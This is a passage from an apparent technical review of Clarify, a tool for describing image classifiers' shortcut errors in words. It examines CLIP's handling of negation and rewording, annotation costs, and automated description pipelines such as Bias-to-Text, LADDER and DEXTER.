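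Confirmation bias is another problem. A user who is convinced that hats cause the errors can keep rewording the phrase until the score goes up, perhaps by luck. Johnson and colleagues recommend that tools deliberately show counter-evidence, in this case people in hats whom the classifier got right. Clarify's second view groups the matching images, so a user can find such examples there. But the page also shows the score, and users may pay more attention to that.

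### Why "no water" is a risky phrase

Several participants described what was missing from the pictures, typing "no water", "not blond" and "no water and dark backgrounds". These are natural ways to describe a difference between two sets, but CLIP handles negation badly.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark that tests how well these models handle negation. In one task, a model has to find pictures that include one thing and exclude another. In another, it chooses between captions that differ only in what they affirm or deny. *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a NegBench result in which CLIP scored 82% on ordinary queries and 3% on their negated counterparts.

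Kim and colleagues tested a ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, the size that Clarify uses for matching. It chose the right caption out of four for 25.4% of one set of photographs, where guessing would give 25%. They also tested how well nine models ranked pictures with, for example, a car and no traffic light above pictures with both. All nine scored between 61% and 63%, where a perfect ranking would score 100%, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

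The training data is part of the cause. *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that captions with a negation are rare and often don't match their pictures. Kim and colleagues report that the paper found negation words in only 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M, a public collection of images and text.

Kim and colleagues also argue that more data would not be enough, because CLIP represents a phrase as a single vector. In their simplified model, every concept c has its own direction in the vector space. An image contains the amount $\alpha_c$ of the concept, which is zero if the concept is absent and positive if it is present. The phrase has a coefficient $\beta_c$ for the same direction, and the similarity is

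$$\mathrm{sim}(I,T)=\sum_c \alpha_c(I)\,\beta_c(T)$$

If two pictures differ only in whether they show water, the one without water gets the higher score for "no water" only if $\beta_{\text{water}}$ is negative. Training pulls the phrase towards pictures that fit it, but those pictures have $\alpha_{\text{water}}=0$, so the product of $\alpha_{\text{water}}$ and $\beta_{\text{water}}$ is zero whatever $\beta_{\text{water}}$ is. This pull therefore never makes $\beta_{\text{water}}$ negative. At best, it leads to a coefficient of zero, which means that water doesn't affect CLIP's score for the phrase.

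Ignoring the unwanted object in "a car but no traffic light" still leaves the car, which is useful, but ignoring it in "no water" leaves almost nothing. The proof covers only the part of training that brings matching images and texts together. Kim and colleagues argue less formally that the part that pushes other pairs apart produces a general response to words like "without" rather than a rejection of the particular object.

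Other evidence shows that CLIP does register negation internally. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy, using vectors from an intermediate layer of CLIP's text encoder. Shifting those vectors in the direction of negation improved results on 900 short queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier. The top-ranked image satisfied the query about 54% of the time, up from 45–47%.

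The simplest solution is for the annotator to name something that is present, typing "forest" instead of "no water". The software could also score the images for "water" and treat low scores as matches, if the Error Score and the choice of threshold worked in both directions. Kim and colleagues' similar method estimates from the image whether the unwanted object is present and subtracts a penalty. This raised the caption result from 25.4% to 79.6%.

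Replacing CLIP with a model that answers questions about images may not solve the problem with negation, since *NegVQA* (2025) found significant problems with it in 20 such models. But the questions don't have to be negated. When Sammani and colleagues used such models to check their search results, they asked whether the unwanted object was in the picture, with "no" as the right answer.

A negation doesn't always ruin the result, since "no water" was one participant's most effective phrase on Waterbirds. If CLIP treated the phrase as "water", a hand-set threshold could still have produced the right two slices with their roles reversed. It is also possible that the participant's other phrases were worse.

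### Small changes of wording

Participants typed "forest", "forests", "trees", "woods" and "greenery" for what was probably the same observation. CLIP gives each of these a different vector, and the slices will differ too.

Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, measured how much such changes matter in a search through about a million video frames. They made small changes to each of 190 search queries and compared the results before and after. Their measure of instability, which gives more weight to the top results, is 0 if the two rankings are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The baseline in their analysis was 0.568.

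Synonyms and paraphrases changed the top results the most. Reordering the words mattered less than removing some of them, which fits other evidence that CLIP treats a text largely as a collection of words. Even adding a full stop changed the ranking. Two models with modified text encoders were more stable, but their results still changed.

These figures probably overstate the problem for Clarify. A search engine shows only the top few results out of a million, so small changes in similarity can replace many of them. Clarify only has to put each image of one class on the correct side of a threshold, so changes in order within a slice have no effect. The software also chooses a new threshold for each wording, which compensates if a synonym raises or lowers all the similarities together, but not if the synonym changes which images CLIP identifies as forests.

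Spelling can matter too. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP to classify news texts and searched for the single-character change that would do the most damage to each one. Accuracy under this attack was 44.5%, and additional training raised it to 63.3%. Most of an annotator's typing errors will be less damaging, because they are not chosen to cause harm. One participant's best phrase on Waterbirds, by both measures, was the misspelled "artic birds".

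### What people notice and can say

Lee and colleagues found it hard to get good feedback from untrained people. Some phrases were too general, and others described the class instead of the errors. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, participants typed "hair" twice. It is difficult to tell people how specific to be without giving away the answer, and these participants also did not know beforehand what the classifier could do.

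Some participants noticed only obvious things, such as large objects. The list for CelebA includes "hats", "signs", "sunglasses" and "teeth". A slight difference in camera angle or face size would be much easier to miss, although a classifier could rely on it just as heavily.

People who notice a difference may not be able to describe it precisely. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a model that misses stop signs "far away from the camera". Two people could disagree about which signs count as far away. Clarify would set the cut-off with a similarity threshold, but CLIP's similarity to "far away" doesn't measure distance, so the cut-off might not match what the user meant.

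People also tend to combine several ideas in one phrase. When Johnson and colleagues let participants write freely in an early version of their study, the participants often joined two groups, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal. The final instructions asked for a single concept. Clarify's participants typed "men or short hair" and "hats or bows". CLIP turns each of these phrases into one vector, so pictures with both features probably score higher than pictures with only one. Scoring the two parts separately and accepting a match with either would be closer to what the person meant.

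Specialised images make every step harder, because the annotator needs expert knowledge and CLIP covers such fields poorly. Lee and colleagues accept that Clarify can help only with failures that someone can describe concisely. If a classifier relied on faint noise from one hospital's scanner, the two sets of pictures could look the same even to an expert, who would then be unable to describe the error.

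## How much human effort does it take?

Participants in Clarify's user study spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset, looking at the errors in one class, typing several phrases and checking their scores. The standard deviation was 2.5 minutes, and times can't be negative, so many people probably finished in a minute or two while a few took much longer.

The participants were English speakers with some programming experience. After a short tutorial, they worked on a class that Lee and colleagues had already chosen. Even so, one participant found it harder than expected to come up with phrases, and another was unsure how much detail to include.

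Other studies suggest that a few minutes per description is realistic. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, students took 30 to 55 minutes to describe 12 sets of photographs, or 2.5 to 4.6 minutes per set, including the time to mark the matching photographs and rate the difficulty. But only about half of the descriptions that the researchers could check were correct, so each correct one took roughly 5 to 9 minutes.

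Finding failures without a prepared page of errors takes longer. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) gave 40 people 15 to 20 minutes per round to search for failures with AdaVision, a tool that retrieves new images matching a typed description. All had taken at least one graduate-level course in machine learning, computer vision or language processing, but only 12 found two or more types of failure in their round with the full tool. Unlike Clarify's users, whose images already have class labels, they also had to judge whether the model was right about each image.

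### How many labels fit into 2.7 minutes?

Lee and colleagues compare their 2.7 minutes with the time it takes to label individual images. They cite *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Quick and Careful Labeling Styles* (Chang, Yang and Igarashi, 2022) for the time people needed to provide 100 high-quality labels, which was 4.4 minutes for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 10.2 minutes for K-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. At those rates, 2.7 minutes is enough for about 61 MNIST labels or 26 K-MNIST labels.

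The first figure, 4.4 minutes per 100 digits, should be 4.7. Chang and colleagues asked 12 people to label carefully and 12 others to label quickly, and the careful group took 4 minutes 42 seconds per 100 digits. The mistake may come from a chart in the paper that prints this time as "4.42", or from the quick group's time of 4 minutes 23 seconds, which rounds to 4.4 minutes. With the correct figure, 2.7 minutes is enough for 57 labels instead of 61.

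The difference between the tasks matters more. Chang and colleagues' participants chose each label from a list of ten, whereas someone labelling the background in Waterbirds only has to choose between land and water. Even the careful group got only about 60% of the K-MNIST labels right. MNIST is the better comparison, at 2.8 seconds per image, and choosing between land and water may be faster still. At one second per image, someone could label 162 images in 2.7 minutes.

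At 2.8 seconds each, labelling every training image would take nearly four hours for Waterbirds and almost 130 hours for CelebA. Writing a phrase takes far less time. Group DRO needs extra annotations on a scale comparable to the original training data. Lee and colleagues say this of existing methods in general, but other researchers had shown two years earlier that far fewer annotations could be enough.

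### What can a few dozen group labels do?

In *Spread Spurious Attribute*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) used a small set of group labels to estimate all the others. They trained a network to predict the shortcut, such as whether the background is land or water, on half of the labelled images and checked it on the other half. They then used the network to label the training images, and trained a classifier on the estimated groups with Group DRO.

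The network that predicts the shortcut also learns from its own confident guesses on unlabelled images. This can go wrong when one group is rare, because the network becomes confident about the common groups first and then trains mostly on those. Nam and colleagues therefore set a separate confidence threshold for each group, so that all groups contribute similar numbers of images. In one test on CelebA, this raised the share of blond men among the images used from 0.68% to 29.5%.

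The table shows their results for different numbers of group labels. The times assume 2.8 seconds per label, and all label counts except 993 and 182,637 are approximate.

| Images with group labels | Waterbirds, labelling time | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, labelling time | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the validation set | 3 minutes (60 labels) | 87.1% | 47 minutes (993 labels) | 86.7% |
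| 10% of the validation set | 6 minutes (120 labels) | 88.9% | 1.6 hours (1,990 labels) | 90.0% |
| Whole validation set | 56 minutes (1,200 labels) | 89.0% | 16 hours (19,900 labels) | 89.8% |
| Training and validation sets (Group DRO) | 4.7 hours (6,000 labels) | 89.2% | 143 hours (182,637 labels) | 88.5% |

With 60 group labels on Waterbirds, Nam and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy by 14.5 points over standard training, from 72.6% to 87.1%. That is almost the same accuracy as labelling everything gives, and 60 labels would take about as long as one Clarify session, about three minutes. In Clarify's study, the average participant's best phrase raised worst-group accuracy by 6.4 points. The gains aren't directly comparable, because Nam and colleagues trained a whole ResNet-50 while Clarify trains one layer on top of CLIP. But they aren't evidence that writing a phrase is a better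 use of three minutes on this dataset.

On CelebA, by contrast, the 993 labels would take about 17 times as long as a Clarify session, and the set contained only eight blond men. With so few examples, the network recognised only 75.7% of blond men as men. Writing a phrase such as "men" takes much less effort, and the average participant's classifier reached 83.7% accuracy on the worst group.

The few-label results rely indirectly on additional group labels, because Nam and colleagues took the learning rate and regularisation for the final classifier from the work on Just Train Twice, a method that needs group labels to choose its settings. Their method also takes much more computing time than Clarify, which retrains a single layer. On one graphics card, estimating the Waterbirds groups took nine hours and training the classifier took another 2.3.

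Like Clarify, *Project and Probe* (2023) leaves CLIP unchanged. It adapts a classifier using between 2 and 128 new images per class on Waterbirds and CelebA. It first uses the original training data to find a few directions in CLIP's vector space, all at right angles to each other, that help to separate the classes. It then fits a small classifier along those directions using only the new images.

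Using fewer directions helps because a small set of images can't reliably determine many parameters. In the paper's analysis, the part of the error that comes from having too few images grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{M}}$$

where d is the number of directions and M is the number of new images. Going from 1,024 directions to 4 makes this term 16 times smaller, but it may also discard a direction that the classifier needs. On a dataset with 17 kinds of animals, the method reached 91.2% accuracy with one new image per class, compared with 87.1% for DFR. With five images per class, the difference was only 0.4 points.

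These new images need class labels but no group labels. Someone has to collect them from the setting where the classifier will be used, and the researchers tuned the method on further labelled images from that setting. The total number of labels is therefore higher than the headline figure.

### Which images should people label?

Active learning saves labeling effort by asking people to label the images that seem most informative, often those on which the model is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why this fails when the model relies on a shortcut. A bird classifier that relies on the background will be confident that a duck in a forest is a landbird, so the software won't ask anyone to label that picture.

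The model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which images to label, but an annotator who already has class labels can look directly at the errors. Clarify's page shows these images and could also be used to collect a few dozen group labels. *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2026) instead tries to get more out of each label. Its method uses the new labels to adjust the assumptions with which the model learns from the rest of the data, rather than only adding them to the training set.

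Some methods avoid this work. *SAGE* (2026) lists a method called DISC at 88.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without group labels, about four points below DFR. Kumar's blurring method also needs no annotator, though Kumar has not compared it with similar methods under the same conditions. At least on Waterbirds, then, a method that uses a written phrase should be judged against methods that take no annotation time.

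### Work outside the 2.7 minutes

Clarify needs a validation set with class labels and enough errors to reveal a pattern. The more accurate the classifier, the larger this set must be. To see 20 errors in a class where the classifier is right 95% of the time, someone has to label about 400 images of that class. At 2.8 seconds each, that takes about 19 minutes, and many images are harder to label than digits. Developers usually have a validation set already, but it may be too small.

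The Waterbirds dataset makes the task unusually easy because its validation set has as many waterbirds on land as on water, so the page shows plenty of errors. The same balance helps Nam and colleagues, who found six images from the smallest group among 58 labeled images. In the training set, only 1.2% of images show waterbirds on land, so finding six would take about 500 random labels, or 24 minutes.

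Choosing the class adds little work if the software picks the one with the most errors. The tutorial adds more, but labelling also requires training. Chang and colleagues' participants spent 5 to 10 minutes on instructions and practice, which the labelling times don't include either. For a single short session, this preparation could take longer than the task.

One annotator may not be enough. Results on Waterbirds varied widely between participants, and perhaps a quarter of them did worse than standard training, even with their best phrases. Asking five people would take 13.5 minutes, enough time to collect nearly 290 labels at the MNIST rate. Someone would then have to choose which of the five phrases to use, and the Error Score isn't reliable enough to guide that choice.

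Checking a description can take longer than writing it. To test each description, Johnson and colleagues looked through a sample of the photographs most similar to it and kept up to 40 that matched. If half of the photographs match, finding 40 means looking at about 80, which would take nearly four minutes at 2.8 seconds each. This check only tests whether the original model does badly on the images described. To find out whether retraining helped, a developer also needs enough images from the affected group to measure the model's accuracy on them. With 80 such images and an accuracy of about 70%, the margin of error is around 10 percentage points, so a gain of 6.4 points could easily go unnoticed.

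These checks produce group labels, which affects the comparison of human effort. A developer who has labelled 80 images to test a phrase could use many of those labels to train a network like Nam and colleagues', but would have to set some aside for a fair test.

### From two classes to a thousand

Each phrase applies to one class, so the work grows with the number of classes. Correcting the background shortcut in Waterbirds properly takes one phrase for waterbirds and another for landbirds, which would double the time to 5.4 minutes. Labels for land and water cover both classes. An annotator could provide about 115 of these labels in 5.4 minutes, close to the number Nam and colleagues used to reach 88.9%.

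At 2.7 minutes per class, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 45 hours. Lee and colleagues used their software to narrow the list to 100 classes, which would take 4.5 hours at the same rate. They don't report how long they spent. The suggested keywords may have sped up the work, but the classes were less familiar than birds and hair colour, which may have slowed it down.

They got phrases for 31 of the 100 classes. If each class took 2.7 minutes, that is 8.7 minutes per phrase used, including the time spent on the other 69. The filter saves time partly by leaving classes out, so it doesn't reduce the work of a complete search of ImageNet.

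If each class had three shortcuts, the 100 classes would need 300 phrases, which would take 13.5 hours. This assumes the second and third shortcuts are as easy to find as the first, which is unlikely if the most obvious one makes the others harder to notice. The annotator would also have to wait for retraining between phrases, since Clarify uses only one phrase per class.

Group labels don't scale well to ImageNet either. Tall grass may matter for partridges and cars for sliding doors, so each class needs its own question. Answering one question for all 50 validation images in each of the 31 classes would take 1,550 labels, or 73 minutes. But the annotator would first have to know what to ask, and a phrase provides that information. Once someone has written "tall grass", CLIP can check every partridge image for it without further labelling.

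### When is a phrase cheaper?

A phrase saves the most time when the affected images are rare and nobody yet knows what they have in common. If a few-label method needs six images from a minority group that makes up a share q of the images, an annotator labelling at random will need about 6/q labels to find them. At 2.8 seconds per label, this takes longer than 2.7 minutes if q is below about 10%. For a group as rare as CelebA's blond men, it would take over half an hour.

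The annotator can narrow the search by looking only at blond faces, of which 5.7% are men. Finding six men would then take about 105 images and five minutes. Writing the phrase is still slightly faster, but checking it could take up the time saved.

Labels are better than descriptions when the developer already knows the shortcut and can easily find examples of every group. Typing "forest" would take seconds and labelling a few minutes, but labels don't depend on CLIP's interpretation of the word, and the labelled images can be used to test the result. Labels are also better if CLIP can't recognise the shortcut, as may happen with the hospital markers in chest X-rays. A radiologist who has noticed the markers may need only a few seconds to label each scan.

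## Can automated descriptions replace the annotator?

Software can also write the descriptions, usually starting from what Clarify's page shows an annotator: a classifier's right and wrong predictions on labelled images. On Waterbirds and CelebA, classifiers corrected with automated descriptions reach about the same worst-group accuracy as classifiers trained with true group labels. But when nobody knows a dataset's shortcuts beforehand, many of the descriptions are irrelevant or wrong, and a person still has to choose among them.

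### Domino names clusters of errors

Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, groups a classifier's errors before describing them. As *LADDER* summarises it, CLIP first turns every image into a vector. A mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several clusters, then groups the images by their vectors, class labels and predictions. Each cluster should contain images that look alike and that the classifier gets wrong in the same way. Finally, Domino averages the vectors in each cluster and finds the text whose CLIP vector is closest to that average.

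The last step is the weakest because it picks the closest text even when none of the candidates fits. Lee and colleagues cite a report that Domino produced the description "mammoth" in a bird classification task. The clusters can be useful without the names, since the students in Johnson and colleagues' study described 73% of Domino's sets correctly.

Domino describes a classifier's errors but does not correct them, so it has no worst-group accuracy of its own. LADDER reports that its retraining method produced lower worst-group accuracy with Domino's slices than with its own.

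### Bias-to-Text finds keywords in captions

Bias-to-Text starts with words instead of clusters. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, use a captioning model called ClipCap to describe the images of a class that the classifier gets wrong. A keyword extractor, YAKE, picks out common terms from the captions. The software then ranks each keyword T by its CLIP score, which is its average similarity to the wrongly classified images minus its average similarity to the correctly classified ones:

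$$s(T)=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{I\in D_{\text{wrong}}}\mathrm{sim}(I,T)-\frac{1}{|D_{\text{correct}}|}\sum_{I\in D_{\text{correct}}}\mathrm{sim}(I,T)$$

For the waterbird class, "bamboo forest" scores 3.61 and "forest" 2.27, while "bird" scores −0.09 because it fits both sets equally well. Two cosines can't differ by more than 2, so the published scores are presumably multiplied by 100.

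The CLIP score is closely related to Clarify's Error Score. Let a(τ) and b(τ) again be the shares of wrongly and correctly classified images with a similarity above τ. Then

$$s(T)=\int\big[a(\tau)-b(\tau)\big]\,d\tau,\qquad \text{Error Score}=\max_\tau\big[a(\tau)-b(\tau)\big]$$

The CLIP score is the area under a curve and the Error Score is the highest point of the same curve, so they can rank keywords differently. Suppose one keyword has a similarity of 0.21 to every error and 0.20 to every correctly classified image. It separates the two sets perfectly, so its Error Score is 1, but its CLIP score is 0.01. Another keyword has a similarity of 0.26 to half of the errors and 0.20 to everything else, so its Error Score is 0.5 and its CLIP score is 0.03. Clarify would rank the first keyword higher, while Bias-to-Text would rank the second higher.

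Kim and colleagues support their score with a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on images that match the keyword. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they measure accuracy by how well the images' similarities to the keyword separate right from wrong predictions, and they calculate the score from the same similarities and predictions. The two would agree closely even if none of the keywords named the cause of the errors.

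To form groups, Bias-to-Text puts keywords that score above 1.0 into sentences such as "a photo of a bird in the forest". CLIP assigns each image to the closest sentence, so there is no similarity threshold to choose, and DRO trains a classifier on the resulting groups. The template for the Waterbirds sentences, "a photo of a bird in the …", only makes sense for places. Whoever wrote it already knew what kind of shortcut to expect, so the pipeline still used some human knowledge.

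### LADDER asks a language model for hypotheses

A keyword can't express everything that might go wrong. LADDER therefore has a language model read whole captions and propose explanations. It also works in the opposite direction from Clarify, looking for what the correctly classified images have and the errors lack:

1. A linear map, fitted on the training images, translates the classifier's own features into CLIP's vector space.
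2. For each class, the software subtracts the average vector of the errors from the average vector of the correct predictions. It retrieves the 200 captions closest to the difference.
3. GPT-4o reads these captions, without the images, and lists features that the classifier may rely on. It writes five test sentences for each.
4. Images with low similarity to a feature's test sentences form a slice. The slice counts as a failure if its error rate is at least 10% above that of the whole class.
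5. For each feature, the software draws a balanced set from held-out images and retrains the classifier's last layer on it. Each new image goes to the version whose feature it matches best.

Treating low similarity as a match avoids CLIP's trouble with negation, since LADDER can use "ocean" where a Clarify user might type "no water".

LADDER's developers also built a dataset to test whether it could find a shortcut that involves a spatial relation. They drew a yellow and a red box on bird photographs and, for most training images of one class, put the yellow box on the left. LADDER's first hypothesis was the relative position of the two boxes, and its four others included small birds and overlapping boxes. But the captions for this test already described where the boxes were, so the language model only had to recognise the pattern in the text.

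### DEXTER gets words from the classifier alone

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) finds words without using any real images. BERT, an older language model, fills the blank in "a picture of a …". Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produces an image from the completed phrase, and the classifier estimates the probability p that the image belongs to the chosen class. To reduce the loss −log p, the software then adjusts a vector that steers BERT's choice of word. This loss alone gave too weak a signal for reliable training, so a second loss term makes BERT more likely to repeat words that have worked well on average.

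Four runs of 1,000 steps, each excluding the words found in earlier runs, give four words per class. For Waterbirds, the landbird words were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and the waterbird words were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". For blond faces in CelebA, the words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

These words describe what the classifier associates with a class, not what its errors have in common. To find the likely errors on Waterbirds, the software averages the CLIP vectors of each class's words and looks for images that are closer to the other class's average, such as a landbird picture closer to "sea" and "lake". It then trains a classifier with DRO on the resulting groups. Carnemolla and colleagues call DEXTER data-free, but only the step that finds the words is, since the sorting and retraining use the labelled dataset.

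DEXTER doesn't need errors, so it could find a shortcut even if every validation image contained it. But it can't tell a shortcut from a legitimate feature. It might produce the word "duck" for a classifier that had learned to recognise waterbirds properly, and nothing in the procedure would mark that word as acceptable.

### How accurate are the retrained classifiers?

The next table compares each pipeline with DRO using the true groups, as listed in the same paper. All figures are percentages for the worst group.

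| Pipeline | Classifier | Waterbirds | DRO with true groups | CelebA | DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-to-Text | Diagnoses Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| LADDER | ResNet-50 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
| LADDER | Vision transformer (ViT) | 84.5 | 53.1 | 83.4 | 80.1 |
| DEXTER | Retrained with Sagawa and colleagues' scheme | 90.5 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 90.0 |

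Every pipeline matches or exceeds the true groups. Kim and colleagues suggest that errors in the official labels may explain why their keywords did slightly better. Chance is a simpler explanation, since the differences are under one point and the results for the true groups vary by 1.3 to 1.5 points.

In Clarify's user study, the average participant's best phrase left the classifier 11.5 points below Group DRO on Waterbirds and 5.5 points below on CelebA. The pipelines clearly do better by this measure, but they have advantages unrelated to the quality of their descriptions. Bias-to-Text and DEXTER use several words and cover both classes of Waterbirds, whereas each participant's result depends on one phrase for one class.

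LADDER's result on Waterbirds is also less impressive than it looks, because its retraining images come from the balanced validation set. Even descriptions that sorted those images at random would leave the backgrounds roughly balanced. In the same paper, ordinary deep feature reweighting, which uses the true group labels, reached 88.2% on Waterbirds.

The pipeline has more to correct on CelebA, where the validation set is skewed. But classifier retraining (CRT), which gives the two hair colours equal weight and uses no descriptions, reached 87.3% in the same comparison. LADDER's hypotheses therefore add at most about 1.6 points over balancing the classes alone.

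### The comparison in the Clarify paper

Automation is easier on Waterbirds and CelebA because an ordinary caption often mentions the shortcut. ImageNet is a harder test. Lee and colleagues ran Bias-to-Text on ImageNet classes for which they had already written phrases and compared the results.

The human phrase was never Bias-to-Text's top keyword, and it was in the top ten for only 5 of the 31 classes. Lee and colleagues also retrained a classifier with Bias-to-Text's top keywords. Accuracy on the resulting minority splits fell from 45.2% to 44.3%, whereas accuracy on the splits from the human phrases rose from 21.1% to 28.7%. They conclude that automated methods need human oversight.

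The first result reflects how closely the wording matches more than whether the keywords are accurate. One human phrase for academic gowns is "many people in robes". Bias-to-Text listed "graduates" and "graduation ceremony", which probably describe many of the same pictures but don't count as a match. For rifles, the human phrase is "wooden barrel" and the top keywords are "person" and "soldier". The classifier recognised none of the eight rifles whose captions mentioned a soldier, so "soldier" seems at least as useful a finding as "wooden barrel".

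A keyword that appears in few captions can still describe the misclassified images as a whole, because Bias-to-Text uses captions only to collect candidate keywords and then scores each one against every image. For the spotlight class, "street lamp" ranked first with a score of 3.32, although only one caption contained it. This score indicates that the misclassified spotlights as a whole look more like street lamps than the correctly classified ones do.

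There are more serious problems with the retraining comparison:

- Lee and colleagues tested only classes in which people had already found a phrase. Nobody checked whether Bias-to-Text could have helped with the other 69 classes they looked through, where its keywords might have succeeded and people had not.
- They used only the top keyword for each class, whereas Bias-to-Text normally combines several. On Waterbirds, Kim and colleagues also dropped keywords with scores of 1.0 or less. In two of the six classes for which Lee and colleagues list the keywords, the best one falls short of this: "person" for academic gowns (0.51) and "black" for loupes (0.01). By its own rule, the pipeline would have left those classes alone.
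- Each classifier was measured on the slices that its own descriptions had defined. The human slices started with many more errors, so they had much more room for improvement.
- The annotators were the researchers themselves, and they had automated help of their own, in the form of keywords from captions of the same images.

The lower starting accuracy of the human slices counts in people's favour, because a tool for finding failures should find the worst ones. But the scoring rule may explain part of the gap. The Error Score measures how well a phrase isolates errors at a particular threshold, while the CLIP score compares averages, so Clarify's procedure would tend to produce slices with more errors even if a program chose the words.

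Because of these problems, the experiment can't show that people write better descriptions than software. It compares experts who had automated suggestions with a program that kept its own first choice. The experts' results support combining people and software at least as much as they support relying on people alone.

A fairer test would choose classes at random, allow people and software the same number of phrases, and set all thresholds by the same rule. It would then measure every retrained classifier on new images from both the slices people described and the slices software described.

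### False descriptions

Automated descriptions can be wrong in ways that a person would notice immediately. For blond faces, the three LADDER hypotheses closest to the real shortcut, gender, were "woman with long hair", "woman wearing red dress" and "a black jacket". The first two mention women, but the classifier is unlikely to rely on a jacket.

LADDER's ImageNet results include a stranger example. For horizontal bars, the gymnastics equipment, the paper lists five features that supposedly help the classifier: "child", "playground", "green leaves", "yellow flower" and "black ant". The last three also appear in the results for the ant class, with almost the same accuracies. This is probably a copying mistake. If it isn't, the pipeline accepted an absurd hypothesis because the accuracies were consistent with it.

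LADDER's test can't exclude such accidents when there are few images. Suppose a classifier gets 40% of the 50 validation images in an ImageNet class wrong. If a hypothesis unrelated to the errors picks out 15 of those 50 images, their error rate will be at least ten percentage points higher than the class's about one time in six. A pipeline that tries many hypotheses will therefore accept some by chance. Testing each accepted hypothesis on new images would remove most of these, whether a person or a program wrote them.

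Longer descriptions can obscure the main point. Carnemolla and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties, using data with too many men among the younger faces. For each class, DEXTER generated 50 images that the classifier accepted, a vision-language model captioned them, and a second instance of the model wrote a report on possible biases. The conclusion of the report on the younger class discussed skin tone first and idealised facial features second. It mentioned a "slight focus" on men only after those, although gender was the only imbalance the researchers had created on purpose.

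People who knew about that imbalance still rated the report 4.2 out of 5 on average. They were judging its clarity as well as its accuracy, so a high rating doesn't mean the report would lead a developer to the right correction. A two-word phrase such as "older men" would have been more useful for retraining and easier to check.

Johnson and colleagues found that people make mistakes too, but no one has checked each of these pipelines' descriptions in an equivalent way, so the error rates aren't comparable.

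### Coverage and running cost

A program can go through every class without getting tired. ClipCap takes about 1.8 hours to caption all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at Kim and colleagues' rate of 0.13 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 45 hours for an annotator working at the user study's pace.

Some pipelines are no faster than a person. DEXTER needs about ten minutes per class to find its words, so ImageNet would take about 167 hours on the hardware Carnemolla and colleagues used, though a developer can shorten this by adding machines. Using GPT-4o in LADDER cost $2.51 for six datasets, because LADDER sends it only text. That figure excludes captioning and retraining.

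An automated search also takes less work to repeat after retraining than Clarify, which needs another session with an annotator to check for remaining failures. Kim and colleagues compared the keywords for a standard classifier with those for one trained with DRO. With DRO, "man" disappeared from the list for blond faces, and the score of "seagull" for landbirds fell from 3.10 to 1.85.

LADDER also handles several shortcuts at once by retraining the last layer separately for each hypothesis. UrbanCars, a dataset of car images, has two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. When both were unusual for the type of car, accuracy dropped by 69.2 points with standard training and 3.8 with LADDER, although average accuracy fell from 96.4% to 92.2%. Clarify would have to correct the two shortcuts one after the other.

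An annotator comparing two sets of pictures can't see some failures. LADDER gave the language model a table of information about breast scans instead of captions. Testing the language model's hypotheses revealed a 19.5-point difference in accuracy between patients aged 70 or over and younger ones, and one of about 10 points between two ways of encoding brightness in the image file. An annotator would be unlikely to guess either difference from the scans.

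However, a pipeline that depends on captions misses whatever the captions leave out. Kim and colleagues warn that captioning models may produce uninformative captions for medical and satellite images. LADDER avoided this problem for chest X-rays by using real radiology reports and a version of CLIP trained on medical images, but many specialised fields have neither.

### Newer models and newer methods

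The published pipelines mostly use models that are now old. DEXTER generates images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and writes its reports with GPT-4o mini. Stronger models should produce fewer of the odd descriptions, but the effect on accuracy may be small. When LADDER used captions from GPT-4o instead of BLIP, worst-group accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.1% on Waterbirds and from 88.9% to 90.3% on CelebA. (The same paper elsewhere gives the GPT-4o results as 94.5% and 91.9%.) Changing the language model that proposed the hypotheses made almost no difference on these two datasets.

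The pipelines already match the true groups on these datasets, so there is little left to gain. A stronger model could show its advantage only on datasets where the shortcut is harder to find, such as ImageNet.

A vision-language model could also look at both sets of pictures, propose a phrase, read its score and try again, as a Clarify user does. Two systems described earlier already do parts of this. UNBOX has a vision-language model describe generated images, and GH-ESD uses one to test hypotheses against real images. The descriptions would no longer depend on captions written before anyone knew what to look for. But the model, like a user, might reword a bad idea until its score rises by luck, and it could make far more attempts.

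Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to outside models in *CB-SLICE*. They argue that a description from a separate captioning or language model has no direct connection to how the classifier reached its decision. The description may fit the pictures and still be wrong about the cause of the errors.

CB-SLICE uses a concept bottleneck model, the kind of classifier that CBDebug corrects. It switches each concept on and off and measures how much the predicted class probabilities change. It keeps the concepts that most affect the predictions for misclassified images, then clusters those images by their concept scores. To explain a cluster, it changes the concepts again and finds which ones most influence whether an image belongs there.

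This tests the classifier directly, which neither Clarify nor Bias-to-Text does. Konforti and colleagues report that CB-SLICE recovers known biases better than earlier methods. However, like CBDebug, CB-SLICE works only with this type of classifier and the concepts the classifier already contains.

### Which failures matter?

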